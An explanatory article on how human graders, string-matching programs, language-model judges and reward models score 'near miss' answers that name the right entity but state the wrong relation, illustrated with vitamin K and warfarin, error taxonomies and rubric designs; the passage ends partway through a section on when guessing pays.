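# Answers that name the right thing but get its role wrong, and how human graders, model judges and reward models treat them

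## What a near miss is and who grades it

A near miss is a wrong answer that names the right person, substance or event but gets its role wrong. Teachers find near misses in exam scripts, and language model developers find them in their models' output. They are awkward to grade because most of their content is correct.

One example question is how vitamin K affects warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting. The correct answer is that vitamin K counteracts it. The liver uses vitamin K to activate the proteins that make blood clot, and in the process the vitamin cycles between an active and an inactive form. Warfarin blocks a step in the return to the active form, as *Effect of medication timing on anticoagulation stability in users of warfarin* explains, so the liver makes fewer working clotting proteins. Vitamin K from food largely bypasses this block, so a large helping of spinach reverses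 some of the drug's effect.

Compare that answer with three others that a student or a chatbot might give:

| Answer | Substance | Effect | Kind of answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vitamin K counteracts warfarin | right | right | correct |
| Vitamin K strengthens warfarin | right | wrong | near miss |
| Vitamin C counteracts warfarin | wrong | right | entity error |
| Vitamin K and warfarin interact | right | missing | vague |

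The near miss "vitamin K strengthens warfarin" differs from the correct answer by one word out of four, but a patient who believes it will do the wrong thing. Doctors monitor people on warfarin with a blood test called the INR, which compares the time their blood takes to clot with the normal time. According to University of Iowa Health Care's patient page *What do I need to know about my diet?*, eating more vitamin K lowers the INR and makes a clot more likely, while eating less raises the INR and makes bleeding more likely. If a patient whose INR is too high thinks vitamin K strengthens warfarin, she will cut out kale and spinach to weaken the drug's effect, and her INR will rise further.

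The vague answer is much less dangerous. *Vitamin K*, a fact sheet for health professionals from the NIH Office of Dietary Supplements, advises people on warfarin to keep their vitamin K intake steady, because a sudden change can increase or decrease the drug's effect. A patient who knows only that the two interact can still follow that advice.

The entity error, "vitamin C counteracts warfarin", is the wrong answer to a question about vitamin K, but it isn't plainly false. In the early 1970s doctors described patients in whom vitamin C seemed to weaken warfarin. *Ascorbic acid-induced warfarin resistance after breast cancer surgery* includes the case of a woman whose clotting time fell from 23 seconds to 14 while she was taking vitamin C for a cold, despite a higher dose of warfarin. Later studies contradicted the idea, and *Potential Drug–Nutrient Interactions of 45 Vitamins, Minerals,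 Trace Elements* calls the literature conflicting.

### A fact with one part left open

All four answers are easier to sort if a fact is treated as a relation between entities, with room for extra details such as dates and quantities. *Halluverse-M3* (Abdaljalil, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a collection of deliberately falsified answers and summaries, describes facts this way. Here the entities are vitamin K and warfarin, and the relation is "counteracts". Changing an entity but keeping the relation produces an entity error. A near miss is a relation error, in which the entities are right but the relation between them has changed.

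A question can be treated as a fact with one part left open. *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (2019) tested what language models know by rewriting questions such as "Who developed the theory of relativity?" as statements with a blank where the answer goes. The open part can be an entity or a relation. "Which vitamin counteracts warfarin?" leaves an entity open, so the bare reply "vitamin K" is correct. It becomes a near miss only if the writer adds that vitamin K boosts the drug. "How does vitamin K affect warfarin?" leaves the relation open. Because the question already names both entities, repeating them shows no knowledge, and all the credit should depend on the verb.

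The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Questions* describes a similar view that philosophers of language commonly start from. On this view, a question sets up a choice among the propositions that count as answers to it, and a false proposition can count. "Gerald Ford was the President of the USA in 1978" answers the question of who was president that year, but wrongly. "Someone over three inches tall was the President" is true, but most theorists would not call it an answer. Like the Ford answer, the near miss about warfarin picks the wrong one of the possible answers. The vague answer is closer to the one about height, because anyone who asks how vitamin K affects warfarin already assumes that the two interact.

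An answer can get a relation wrong in more than one way. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, a 2026 paper that classifies the errors models make when turning structured data into sentences, separates outputs that swap the roles of two entities ("Smith hired Jones" becomes "Jones hired Smith") from outputs that connect the right entities with a different relation. Swapping the roles does no harm in the warfarin case, because the drug and the vitamin work against each other. The harmful error there is the change of direction from weaker to stronger.

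Language models make that kind of error without anyone planting it. *REPAIR* (2026), a paper on search tools for scientific literature, describes a model that had to write a search query to fit a medical document. The document linked microalbuminuria, a small excess of protein in the urine, to a higher risk of heart disease, but the model wrote a query about a lower risk. *REPAIR* attributes such reversals to the training text, where opposite terms such as "increase" and "decrease" often appear in similar contexts.

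### Who does the grading

The oldest kind of grader is a person with a mark scheme, which sets out what earns credit and how much. In *Assessing the accuracy and quality of artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot-generated responses*, Shiferaw, Zheng and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-3.5, a model now long out of date, 18 questions about drug treatment, each of them twice. Five investigators checked the 36 responses against guidelines and textbooks and scored each from 0 for wrong to 3 for accurate. They discussed any response on which fewer than four of them agreed.

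They caught a near miss about warfarin. The question concerned a man taking 7.5 mg a day whose INR was 1.7, which is too low and calls for a higher dose. One response named the right drug and test, set out a dosing table and did the arithmetic correctly. Its only error was to lower the dose, to 6.4 mg, which the investigators noted could lead to a clot.

People don't always know enough to catch a near miss. In *Assessment of community pharmacists' knowledge, attitudes, awareness, and practice-related responses*, Alayyad, Abu Arqoub and colleagues (2026) surveyed 329 pharmacists in the northern West Bank. While 84.8% knew that diet can affect warfarin treatment, only 35.3% knew that doctors use vitamin K to reverse the drug when it has thinned the blood too far, and 58.1% got that item wrong. The pharmacists weren't grading answers, and some may have had treatment practice in mind rather than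 the chemistry. Still, the results are evidence that a person can know two things are connected without knowing the direction of the effect. A grader with that gap in knowledge and no reference answer can't tell the near miss from the correct answer.

Summary scores can also hide the problem. In *ChatGPT and Gemini in warfarin counseling* (Erkan, Rahman and colleagues, 2025), four heart surgeons rated two chatbots' replies to 40 patients' questions on a five-point scale. Both chatbots averaged above 4 for scientific adequacy, but a chatbot could score that high even if one or two of its replies got the direction of an effect backwards.

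The cheapest grader to run is a program that matches strings. The strictest version accepts only answers identical to the reference, so it rejects both the near miss and the correct paraphrase "it makes the drug weaker". A looser version measures how many words two answers share. One standard measure, Jaccard similarity, divides the number of shared words by the number of distinct words in the two answers together. Against the reference "vitamin K counteracts warfarin", the near miss scores 3/5, or 0.6, and the correct paraphrase scores 0.

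Zhao and Li (2026), in *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring*, tested how well word overlap, measured by Jaccard similarity, separates right from wrong answers in a set of 996 school science answers. In random pairs of one right and one wrong answer, Jaccard similarity ranked the right one higher about 74% of the time. The three language models in the study did so 87% to 91% of the time.

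A language model used in this way is called a judge. Its prompt contains the question, the answer and usually a reference answer, and it returns a verdict or a score. It can recognise a paraphrase, which a string matcher can't, but this flexibility can also lead it to accept wrong answers. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of automatic graders and found that string-matching programs err mostly by rejecting correct answers, whereas judges, with some exceptions, lean towards accepting wrong ones, a tendency called leniency.

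The last kind of grader is a reward model. It is also built from a language model, but it is trained on people's preferences between answers and gives each answer a single number. Its input is normally the question and the answer, without a reference answer.

### Two ways to get a grade wrong

A false acceptance is a wrong answer that the grader marks correct, and a false rejection is a correct answer that the grader marks wrong. Gupta and Joshi call these false positives and false negatives, and add that what counts as an error depends on what the designer of the grading meant to reward. A correct answer reached by bad reasoning should be marked correct if only the final answer matters, but marking it correct is a false acceptance if the reasoning matters too. For example, when the question is which vitamin counteracts warfarin, the near miss "Vitamin K, because it boosts the drug" names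 the right vitamin but gives a wrong reason.

False acceptances and false rejections trade off against each other, and raw counts of them can mislead. In Zhao and Li's study, with the pass mark at 3 out of 4, GPT made 77 of each. The study's other figures imply that only 250 of the 996 answers were correct, so GPT accepted about 10% of the wrong answers and rejected about 31% of the right ones. Qianwen, a stricter judge, accepted only 6% of the wrong answers but rejected half of the right ones.

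Neither term applies directly to a reward model, because it outputs only a score, with no pass mark. The nearest equivalent to a false acceptance is a near miss that scores at least as high as the correct answer to the same question.

### How a grade becomes a training signal

Developers also use grades to train models, so a mistake in grading can spread. The best-known procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), described in Liu, Shi and Sun's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026). Developers start with a model that has already learned to imitate good answers written by people. They show people two answers to the same question and ask which is better. They use many such choices to train a reward model, adjusting it until it tends to score the preferred answers higher than the others. Finally, they have the original model answer questions, score its answers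 with the reward model, and adjust it to make high-scoring answers more probable, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point.

Liu and colleagues use a real pair of answers to the question of who the South African president is. One model replied "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions change, and suggested checking a recent source. The person comparing them preferred the Ramaphosa answer. Ideally, the reward model would learn from this that wrong names are bad, but the preferred answer is also longer and more guarded, and the recorded preference doesn't show which of these differences led to the choice.

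When the pair includes a near miss, one answer might be a fluent, well-organised paragraph on how vitamin K strengthens warfarin, and the other a terse line that correctly says vitamin K weakens it. Someone who doesn't know the pharmacology, or who is reading fast, picks the paragraph. A single choice like that probably has little effect among thousands. If many people choose the same way, though, the reward model learns to give fluent near misses high scores, even though nobody decided they were acceptable, and the last stage of training makes the language model write more of them.

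In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, now common for mathematics and code, the verdict of a program or judge is used directly as the reward. Gupta and Joshi note that GRPO, a widely used algorithm for this training, amplifies whatever the grader accepts, including wrong answers.

### Do near misses get through more often?

Checking a model's output to correct it or train the model is a form of oversight, which can only fix the errors it catches. So it matters whether graders accept near misses more often than other wrong answers and, if they do, why.

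Word overlap can't fully explain why graders would accept near misses more often than entity errors. "Vitamin C counteracts warfarin" is an entity error, but it also shares three words out of four with the correct answer and gets the same 0.6. If graders do accept near misses more often, there must be another cause. For instance, they might check less carefully once they see the right name, or they might know that two things are linked but not in which direction.

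Models may find relation errors harder to recognize than entity errors. Abdaljalil and colleagues showed 14 language models an original answer next to its falsified version and asked what type of error it contained. On English questions, GPT-4o identified 96.1% of the entity errors and 86.7% of the relation errors, and every other model also did worse on relations, by roughly 10 to 12 percentage points. But the task tested whether models could name the type of error, and a model might well notice that an answer is wrong and still misclassify the error. All the models had more trouble with wholly invented statements than with relation errors.

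Zhao and Li's results suggest the opposite. Their three judges gave answers labeled as contradicting the reference an average of 1.27 out of 4, lower than the 1.57 they gave irrelevant answers. A reversed relation would normally be labeled a contradiction. But these judges had the reference answer and an explicit instruction to score the accuracy of relations separately, and a reward model usually gets neither.

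## How to tell a wrong relation from other errors

An annotator labels the error in an answer by comparing the answer with the reference piece by piece, so the label depends on how claims are divided into pieces. In Halluverse-M3, Abdaljalil and colleagues write every claim as ⟨relation; entities; attributes⟩. For example, "The FDA approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019" becomes ⟨approved; FDA, first Ebola vaccine; 2019⟩. Attributes include dates, quantities and polarity, which is whether the claim affirms or denies something.

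The annotator then aligns each claim in the answer with the reference claim about the same fact, if there is one. An entity error changes at least one entity and nothing else. A relation error keeps the entities but changes the relation, the attributes or both. A claim that aligns with nothing in the reference is a sentence error. The vaccine sentence and the false versions below are adapted from *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK* (Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov, 2021), a study of errors in machine-written news summaries.

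| False claim | What changed | Label in Halluverse-M3 |
|---|---|---|
| The FDA approved the first COVID-19 vaccine in 2019 | an entity | entity error |
| The FDA rejected the first Ebola vaccine in 2019 | the relation | relation error |
| The FDA approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2014 | an attribute | relation error |
| China has started trials of a COVID-19 vaccine | nothing to align with | sentence error |

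These definitions have no label for a claim in which both an entity and the relation are wrong. Abdaljalil and colleagues didn't need one, because they planted a single small error in each text. Real answers can contain such claims, and an annotator should record both errors.

The wrong year in the third row is a poor example of a near miss. It leaves the FDA's role intact, and a grader can catch it by checking a number, without checking who did what to whom. If a dataset counts wrong dates as relation errors, a grader that checks dates and ignores verbs will seem better at catching near misses than it is. Polarity errors do count as relation errors, since "did not approve" reverses the claim about as thoroughly as "rejected" does.

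Wrong dates and quantities are better put in separate classes, as *FRED* (Tan, Huang and Wu, 2025) does when labelling errors in answers about company finances. There are two exceptions. When the question is "When was Samsung founded?", the date is the answer, so a wrong date is like a wrong entity. Some words about time also express a relation. *HalluVerse25* (Abdaljalil, Kurban and Serpedin, 2025), an earlier collection of falsified biographical sentences, counts it as a relation error to say that an astronaut landed on the Moon after the Apollo missions instead of during them. That seems right, because the change alters how two events relate.

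### A procedure for annotators

The following steps adapt these definitions to grading:

1. Complete the reference. If it is only a name, insert it into the question. For "Which vitamin counteracts warfarin?", the reference "vitamin K" becomes "Vitamin K counteracts warfarin".
2. Write the answer as separate statements, replacing pronouns with names. Keep a cause and its effect, or a condition and its result, in the same statement.
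3. Align each statement with the reference statement about the same fact. If there isn't one, check the statement against another source.
4. Compare the entities, ignoring their order for now. If one is wrong, record an entity error.
5. Compare the relations. Look at the verb, then the direction (who acts on whom, and whether an effect goes up or down), then qualifiers such as "not", "may" and "only". Record wrong dates and quantities separately.
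6. If the relations differ, ask whether both statements could be true. If they can't, record a relation error. If the reference implies the answer's version, the answer is vague but true. If it neither implies the answer's version nor rules it out, check another source.
7. Go back to the reference and list whatever the answer left out.

Step 2 is easy to get wrong because splitting an answer into small pieces can delete the link that contains the error. In *Face4RAG*, Xu, Cai and colleagues (2024) tested ways of checking Chinese-language answers against the documents they drew on. Their own method, which had GPT-4 keep logically connected sentences together before checking them, caught 93% of answers with a planted causal error and 99% of those with swapped entities. When they replaced that step with a conventional way of splitting answers, the figures fell to 32% and 74%. Both versions caught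 every direct contradiction, such as "inducing fatigue" for "eliminating fatigue". A short statement is therefore probably enough to check for a plainly reversed verb, but checking a causal claim requires keeping the cause and effect together.

Step 7 resembles an older scheme for grading students. Nielsen, Ward and Martin (2009), in *Recognizing entailment in intelligent tutoring systems*, broke each reference answer into facets, which are small relations between its words. Annotators then judged whether a student's answer showed understanding of each facet or contradicted it. Starting from the reference exposes omissions, which a check of the answer's own statements misses because it covers only what the answer adds. For example, "Vitamin K and warfarin interact" passes a check of its own statements because it adds nothing false, but a check of the reference's facets shows that the student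 never said what the vitamin does to the drug.

### Two forms of near miss

When a question asks for the relation itself, such as "How does vitamin K affect warfarin?", a near miss has only one statement to check, and you can find the error at step 5.

When the question asks for a name, the error is in what the answer adds to the name. Suppose the question is "Which vitamin counteracts warfarin?" and the answer is "vitamin K, which strengthens warfarin". The name correctly answers the question, but the added clause is false and contradicts that answer. A grader whose reference is just "vitamin K" will see a match and may stop there. Completing the reference in step 1 lets the grader check the added clause against it.

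The question doesn't always supply the fact needed to classify an error. Suppose the question is "Who directed *Jaws*?" and the answer is "Steven Spielberg, who also wrote the novel". Peter Benchley wrote the novel, but neither the question nor the reference "Steven Spielberg" mentions that. The added clause is then a sentence error by the Halluverse-M3 definitions, because there is nothing to align it to. If the annotator looks up the novel's author, the clause becomes an entity error, because the relation "wrote" is right and the name is wrong. For a grader, the answer is a near miss in both cases, because it names the right director but gives him a role he didn't have.

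Annotators can avoid this problem by asking whether the answer as a whole is about the right entity and whether everything it says about that entity's role is true. If the entity is right but something about its role is false, the answer is a near miss, however its individual statements are labeled. Recording which of the two forms it takes is still useful, because an examiner who wants only a name might accept "vitamin K, which strengthens warfarin", but one who asks how vitamin K affects warfarin could not accept "it strengthens it".

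### Hard cases

Swapped roles can be labelled as either entity errors or relation errors. Suppose company A sued company B, but the answer says B sued A. Written as ⟨sued; A, B⟩ and ⟨sued; B, A⟩, the true and false claims share a relation and differ in both entity positions, which makes the swap an entity error in Halluverse-M3. But "B sued A" also means "A was sued by B". Written as ⟨was sued by; A, B⟩, the false claim has the right entities in the right positions and the wrong relation.

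Published schemes differ in the same way. Pagnoni and colleagues count swaps as entity errors. *Fine-grained Hallucination Detection and Editing for Language Models* (Mishra, Asai and colleagues, 2024) gives "Lionel Messi acquired PSG", when in fact the football club acquired him, as its example of a relation error. Xu and colleagues have a separate class called entity inversion, which is wider than the lawsuit case because it also covers details attached to the wrong things. In their example, a silkworm spends 25 to 32 days between hatching and spinning its cocoon and 15 to 18 days as a pupa, and the false version swaps the two periods.

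Graders should count a swap like the one in the lawsuit as a relation error. Every name in it is correct, so a grader who only checks names will miss it, as with "vitamin K strengthens warfarin". Annotators should also label it as a swap so that others can regroup the data. They should first check that the order matters, since "A married B" and "B married A" mean the same thing.

Errors about cause and correlation are harder to identify, because a causal claim may go beyond the reference without contradicting it. If the reference links microalbuminuria to a higher risk of heart disease and the answer says that it causes heart disease, both could be true. Xu and colleagues count an added causal link as an error, under a class called causal confusion that also includes reversing cause and effect. That makes sense when the task is to report what a document says, but when the question is about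 the world, the annotator has to find out whether the link is causal before calling the answer false. If the reference instead says that smoking causes lung cancer and the answer says the two are correlated, the answer is true but incomplete.

"Invented" is a stronger claim than "contributed to". Whoever invented a device contributed to it, so if the reference says "invented", the answer "contributed to" is weak but not false. If the reference says that someone was one of several contributors, the answer "invented" is a relation error because it takes credit away from the others.

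Abdaljalil and colleagues are stricter in their annotation guide for HalluVerse25. They treat a change from "collaborated with Dr. Smith" to "supervised Dr. Smith" as a relation error, although a supervisor can also be a collaborator. Their annotators had to decide whether an edit had made a sentence inaccurate compared with the original, whereas a grader has to decide whether an answer is wrong.

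An answer that uses a different verb from the reference may be vague rather than wrong. "Vitamin K and warfarin interact" is true, because the reference's "counteracts" implies that the two interact. A literal reading of the Halluverse-M3 definition would still make it a relation error, since it has the right entities and a different relation. Step 6 separates it from near misses, and step 7 records what it leaves out.

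The schemes' treatment of dates, swaps and causes differs enough that their counts of "relation errors" aren't interchangeable:

| Scheme | Wrong date | Swapped roles | Wrong causal link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abdaljalil and colleagues, Halluverse-M3 | relation | entity or relation, depending on wording | relation |
| Abdaljalil and colleagues, HalluVerse25 | entity | not specified | relation |
| Mishra and colleagues | entity | relation | not specified |
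| Pagnoni and colleagues | circumstance | entity | discourse link, if between statements |
| Xu and colleagues | knowledge error | entity inversion | causal confusion |
| Tan and colleagues | temporal | not specified | relation |

### How far annotators agree

Researchers usually report agreement between annotators as kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. For Halluverse-M3, two native speakers of each language labelled the errors independently. Abdaljalil and colleagues report a kappa of 0.83 for English, 0.79 for Arabic, 0.76 for Turkish and 0.74 for Hindi. For HalluVerse25, kappa is between 0.72 and 0.81. Nielsen and colleagues report a kappa of 0.73 for their facets, with annotators agreeing on 86.2% of the labels.

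Annotators for the two Halluverse collections had a fairly easy job, though. Each saw an original text next to an edited copy that was meant to contain one error of one type. Agreement is lower when people have to find a model's own mistakes. Pagnoni and colleagues had three crowd workers compare each of 4,942 summary sentences with the source news article. Kappa was 0.58 on whether a sentence contained an error and, among sentences that all three workers called wrong, only 0.39 on the type of error. Mishra and colleagues had trained students check chatbot answers against the web. Pairs of students agreed 75.1% of the time on whether a sentence contained an error and 60.3% of the time on its exact type. Agreement on real answers will probably be closer to these figures than to Halluverse-M3's.

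Wrong relations are hard to tell from wrong entities because changing either the name or the verb can often correct the same false sentence. "Spielberg wrote *Jaws*" becomes true with "Benchley" in place of "Spielberg", or with "directed" in place of "wrote". Tan and colleagues may have run into this difficulty when they trained a small language model, Phi-4, on the data from Mishra and colleagues. The model found 80% of the entity errors, but only 42% of its entity labels were correct. It found 56% of the relation errors, and 72% of its relation labels were correct. Tan and colleagues suggest that the boundary between the two classes is blurred. Their figures would fit a model that labels some relation errors as entity errors, but they would also fit one that confuses entity errors with some other class.

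Human annotators also have trouble telling a wrong relation from an unsupported claim. When one of Pagnoni and colleagues' workers disagreed with the other two about a wrong relation, the dissenter often said that the information wasn't in the article. If an article says the FDA approved a vaccine, one person may see "the FDA rejected it" as a distortion of that fact, and another may see it as a new claim with no support. Both know the sentence is wrong, but only the first would count it as a relation error.

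Going through the categories may still help people decide whether an answer is wrong. Pagnoni and colleagues found that their workers' majority verdict agreed with an expert's with a kappa of 0.86, compared with 0.65 in earlier work with three crowd workers. They credit their detailed categories, but they also trained and tested their workers, which could account for some of the improvement.

### How common relation errors are

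Relation errors make up a small share of the mistakes that annotators have found in models' own writing. Mishra and colleagues collected answers to 200 questions from each of three chatbots. In ChatGPT's answers, 4.7% of the errors were relation errors and 42.7% were entity errors. For Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, the shares were 2.8% and 55.7%. An appendix gives a different breakdown for the annotated data, with 2% relation errors and 28.4% entity errors. Entity errors were at least nine times as common as relation errors in each of these comparisons.

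The gap is smaller in news summaries. Pagnoni and colleagues found a wrong relation in about 10% of the faulty summaries and an entity error in 36%. The share with a wrong relation ranged from 4% to 16% across nine summarisation systems. Xu and colleagues labelled 1,200 answers from six models and found logical fallacies, a group that includes false causal links, in 7% of the answers that didn't match their sources. That group excludes reversed verbs and entity inversions, so the 7% doesn't cover all relation errors.

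Collections of planted errors can't show how often relation errors occur naturally, because their makers choose how many of each type to include. Relation errors make up 19.9% of the errors that Mishra and colleagues planted in their training data, several times their share of the errors in the chatbots' own answers.

The natural shares probably understate near misses. Pagnoni and colleagues count swapped roles as entity errors, and Mishra and colleagues count wrong dates as entity errors, which makes the entity class look larger. Annotators may also overlook relation errors. In Pagnoni and colleagues' data, a worker who disagreed with the other two about a wrong relation often saw no error, although the same was true of most other error types. The ChatGPT version dates from March 2023 and the summarisation systems from 2020 or earlier, so current models may make a different mix of mistakes.

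The mix of errors also depends heavily on the question. Most of these figures come from open-ended answers and summaries, where a model must supply many names and can get any of them wrong. When a question asks for the relation, a wrong answer will usually get the relation wrong, so most wrong answers on an exam of such questions could be near misses.

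## How much credit a near miss should get

A near miss can earn anywhere from zero to full marks, depending on the scoring rule. Suppose an examiner asks "Which vitamin affects warfarin, and how?" and the reference answer is "Vitamin K counteracts warfarin". The table shows what five answers would score, from 0 to 1, under six rules.

| Answer | Exact match | Contains "vitamin K" | Word overlap | All-or-nothing | Two-point rubric | Two-point rubric with a cap |
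|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vitamin K counteracts warfarin | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Vitamin K weakens warfarin | 0 | 1 | 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Vitamin K strengthens warfarin (near miss) | 0 | 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Vitamin C counteracts warfarin (entity error) | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Vitamin K and warfarin interact (vague) | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Word overlap here is Jaccard similarity. Under all-or-nothing marking, a grader who knows the subject gives 1 to a complete, correct answer and 0 to anything else. The two-point rubric gives half the score for naming vitamin K and half for saying that it works against the drug. The capped version uses the same rubric but gives 0 to any answer that misstates the effect.

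The near miss scores best when a program checks only for the name, because the verb then doesn't affect the score. Word overlap gives it the same score as the correct paraphrase "vitamin K weakens warfarin", since each answer replaces the same single word of the reference. The near miss also scores higher than the vague answer, even though the vague answer is true.

The two-point rubric gives all three flawed answers half credit. The cap lowers the near miss below the vague answer, which makes sense if a false statement is worse than a missing one. But the cap applies only to errors about the effect, so the entity error still gets half credit. An examiner who thinks naming the wrong vitamin is just as bad needs a second cap for that error.

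Some graders of language models already separate vague answers from wrong ones. The judge's instructions in *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026) allow partial credit for an answer that is imprecise but "directionally correct". For a contradiction, the judge instead asks whether a knowledgeable reader would find the answer materially wrong. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a test of models' factual knowledge, gives 1 for a correct answer, −1 for an incorrect one and 0 for one that is accurate but lacks detail, such as "25" when the reference is 24.8. "Vitamin K strengthens warfarin" would get −1 because it differs in meaning from the reference.

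Jackson and colleagues count an answer as correct if it "fully contains" the reference, so a grader could still accept a near miss that adds a false clause to a correct name. If the reference were only "vitamin K", a grader who took the rule literally would give full marks to "vitamin K, which strengthens warfarin".

School exam boards have rules for this kind of addition. When a question asks for a set number of responses and a student gives extra ones, AQA (2019), a British board, tells markers that each error cancels a correct response, or "right + wrong = wrong". A marker who extended that principle to the false clause would give the answer nothing. In another booklet, AQA (2019) gives two labels that mark schemes can use for unwanted statements. "Ignore" means that the statement earns nothing but doesn't cancel the mark, and "do not accept" means that it is a wrong answer. Whoever writes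 the mark scheme has to decide which label applies to "it boosts the drug".

### What a wrong relation costs in a longer rubric

Rubrics for language models often have far more than two criteria, and with equal weights, each extra criterion reduces the penalty for a wrong relation. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) measures this as failure score retention, the largest share of the score that an answer can keep after failing one core criterion and meeting all the others. The share is 1/2 for two equal criteria, 4/5 for five and 19/20 for twenty.

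Equal weights can rank a wrong answer above a right one. In an example from *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026), an answer that gets the capital of France wrong outscores one that says Paris, because the wrong answer has a heading and a friendly closing. Unequal weights help only if the designer gives the most important criteria the most weight. Aich and colleagues compared the weights in expert-written rubrics with the opinions of five experts simulated by a language model. In 10 of 48 rubrics, the criteria that the simulated experts considered less essential tended to carry more weight.

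The rubric in Zhao and Li's study of school science answers has five equal parts:

- concept coverage: whether the answer includes the required concepts;
- relation accuracy: whether it connects them correctly;
- reasoning completeness: whether it explains enough;
- contradiction control: whether it avoids claims that conflict with the reference;
- domain relevance: whether it stays on the subject.

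Each of the five parts gets 0 to 4 points, and the final score is their average, with a pass mark of 3.0. An answer that gets 0 for relation accuracy and 4 for everything else averages 3.2 and passes.

A careful judge shouldn't score a near miss that way, because a reversed relation also contradicts the reference. If contradiction control drops to 0 too, the average is 2.4 and the answer fails. Even with a 2 there, the average is 2.8 and the answer still fails. So an otherwise perfect near miss fails only if the judge deducts points for the same mistake under more than one criterion. Some instructions discourage that. The judge's prompt in *QUBRIC* (2026), for example, forbids letting the score on one criterion influence another, so a judge has little reason to lower concept coverage because of a wrong verb.

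Zhao and Li's three judges took off points in more than one part of the score. Answers labelled contradictory averaged 1.27 per part, or about 6.3 points out of 20, compared with 2.48 per part for partly correct but incomplete answers and 3.08 for correct ones. Even if every contradictory answer got 0 for relation accuracy, the other four parts would average only about 1.6 each.

These results are encouraging, but "contradictory" is only close to "near miss". Dzikovska, Nielsen and Brew (2012) explain in *Towards Effective Tutorial Feedback for Explanation Questions* that a pupil's whole answer was labelled "contradictory" if it contradicted any of the facets that Nielsen and colleagues had marked in the reference. The label would therefore cover a pupil who named the wrong mineral as well as one who reversed a relation. The conversion from facets to labels was also automatic, and Dzikovska,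 Nielsen and colleagues (2013) found in *SemEval-2013 Task 7* that it wasn't perfectly accurate. They corrected the test data by hand but didn't have the resources to check the rest.

Dzikovska, Nielsen and Brew add that few answers mixed correct and contradictory parts. We can therefore learn little from the low average about a long, good explanation with one reversed link, the kind of answer most likely to score 3.2. Zhao and Li also don't break down the five parts by label, or report how many of the wrong answers that passed were contradictory. Some contradictory answers could have passed even with an average of 1.27.

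Zhao and Li's data are a reason to give relations more weight. For all three judges, relation accuracy correlated more strongly with the official verdict of correct or incorrect (0.59 to 0.65) than the other four parts did. Contradiction control correlated at only 0.29 to 0.43, perhaps because an incomplete or irrelevant answer can be wrong without contradicting anything.

Another option is to group criteria and give an answer the group's points only if it meets all of them. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tested this by editing a model's answers to 300 clinical cases. When a judge scored each criterion separately and added up the points, naming a relevant item without analyzing it raised the score by 7.3 points. When the same criteria were grouped, it lowered the score by 0.3 points. Paraphrasing without changing the meaning moved either score by about 1 point, so the 7.3-point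 increase is more than noise. The edits added names without stating false relations, but they show how much credit a name alone can earn.

The method that *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* proposes also gives each group a failure clause, which describes a mistake that loses all the group's points. The clause works like the cap in the warfarin table, and for warfarin it could be "fails if the answer gets the direction of the effect wrong". Recommending a needless high-risk test changed the score by 0.3 under the additive rubric and by −5.8 under the new method. The method still adds the groups' scores together, so a near miss can keep the points from any group its error doesn't affect.

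### Arguments for and against partial credit

The main argument for partial credit is that a near miss can show real knowledge. A student who answers "vitamin K strengthens warfarin" knows which vitamin matters, while one who answers "vitamin B12" doesn't. All-or-nothing marking gives both 0, so it can't distinguish partial knowledge from none. For similar reasons, many medical faculties give partial credit on questions where students judge several statements or choose several options, according to *Dealing with flawed items in examinations*, which discusses German exams.

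But a student who writes the near miss shows no more knowledge than one who writes "vitamin K and warfarin interact", and also believes something false. It is hard to see why the near miss should earn more. A teacher can also record what went wrong without giving points for it, and give feedback that helps the student more than a score of 0.5. Dzikovska, Nielsen and Brew designed their labels so that a tutor can encourage a student with an incomplete answer to fill the gaps, but tell a student with a contradictory answer that something needs to change.

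Partial credit also raises a learner's score with each step towards the right answer. Someone who moves from "vitamin B12 strengthens warfarin" to "vitamin K strengthens warfarin" has made progress that all-or-nothing marking doesn't reward. This argument is strongest for answers that need many steps. It is weaker in the warfarin case, where a learner who knows the vitamin and guesses the direction will be right about half the time, so even all-or-nothing marking soon rewards the correct answer. With partial credit, the learner may also settle for the near miss, which matters most when the grades train a model.

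The main argument against partial credit is that people act on the role an answer gives to the thing it names. A patient whose INR is already too high would be better off with no answer than with one that correctly names vitamin K but leads her to cut out spinach.

A rule that gives every near miss 0 ignores differences in how much harm the errors can do. Some wrong relations are dangerous, but someone who thinks Spielberg wrote *Jaws* will probably come to no harm. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, published in *Nature* in 2026, makes the general point that how serious an error is depends on the context: inventing the meaning of an acronym matters less than getting an elevator's capacity limit wrong.

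A score of 0 may also be too generous. If "I don't know" also scores 0, a harmful answer scores no worse than an admission of ignorance. If harm is the reason to refuse partial credit, it is also a reason to give the worst near misses a negative score. An exam in *Comparison of electronic versus conventional assessment methods in ophthalmology residents* scored choices from −5 (life-threatening) to 5 (absolutely essential), with 0 for choices that neither help nor harm.

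The disagreement is partly about what a score should measure. A near miss should score higher than a blank answer if the score measures closeness to the right answer, but often lower if it measures what happens when someone relies on the answer.

### When guessing pays

The credit for a near miss also affects whether someone who is unsure should answer at all. Let *p* be the chance that an answer is right, and suppose it will be a near miss otherwise. A right answer scores 1, a near miss scores *c* and "I don't know" scores *a*. The expected score from answering is *p* + (1 − *p*)*c*, so answering pays when

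*p* + (1 − *p*)*c* > *a*.

If *c* is less than 1, this rearranges to

*p* > (*a* − *c*)/(1 − *c*).

With *a* = 0.3, the threshold changes as follows:

| Credit for a near miss | Answering pays when the chance of being right is |
|---|---|
| −1 | above 65% |
| 0 | above 30% |
| 0.2 | above 12.5% |
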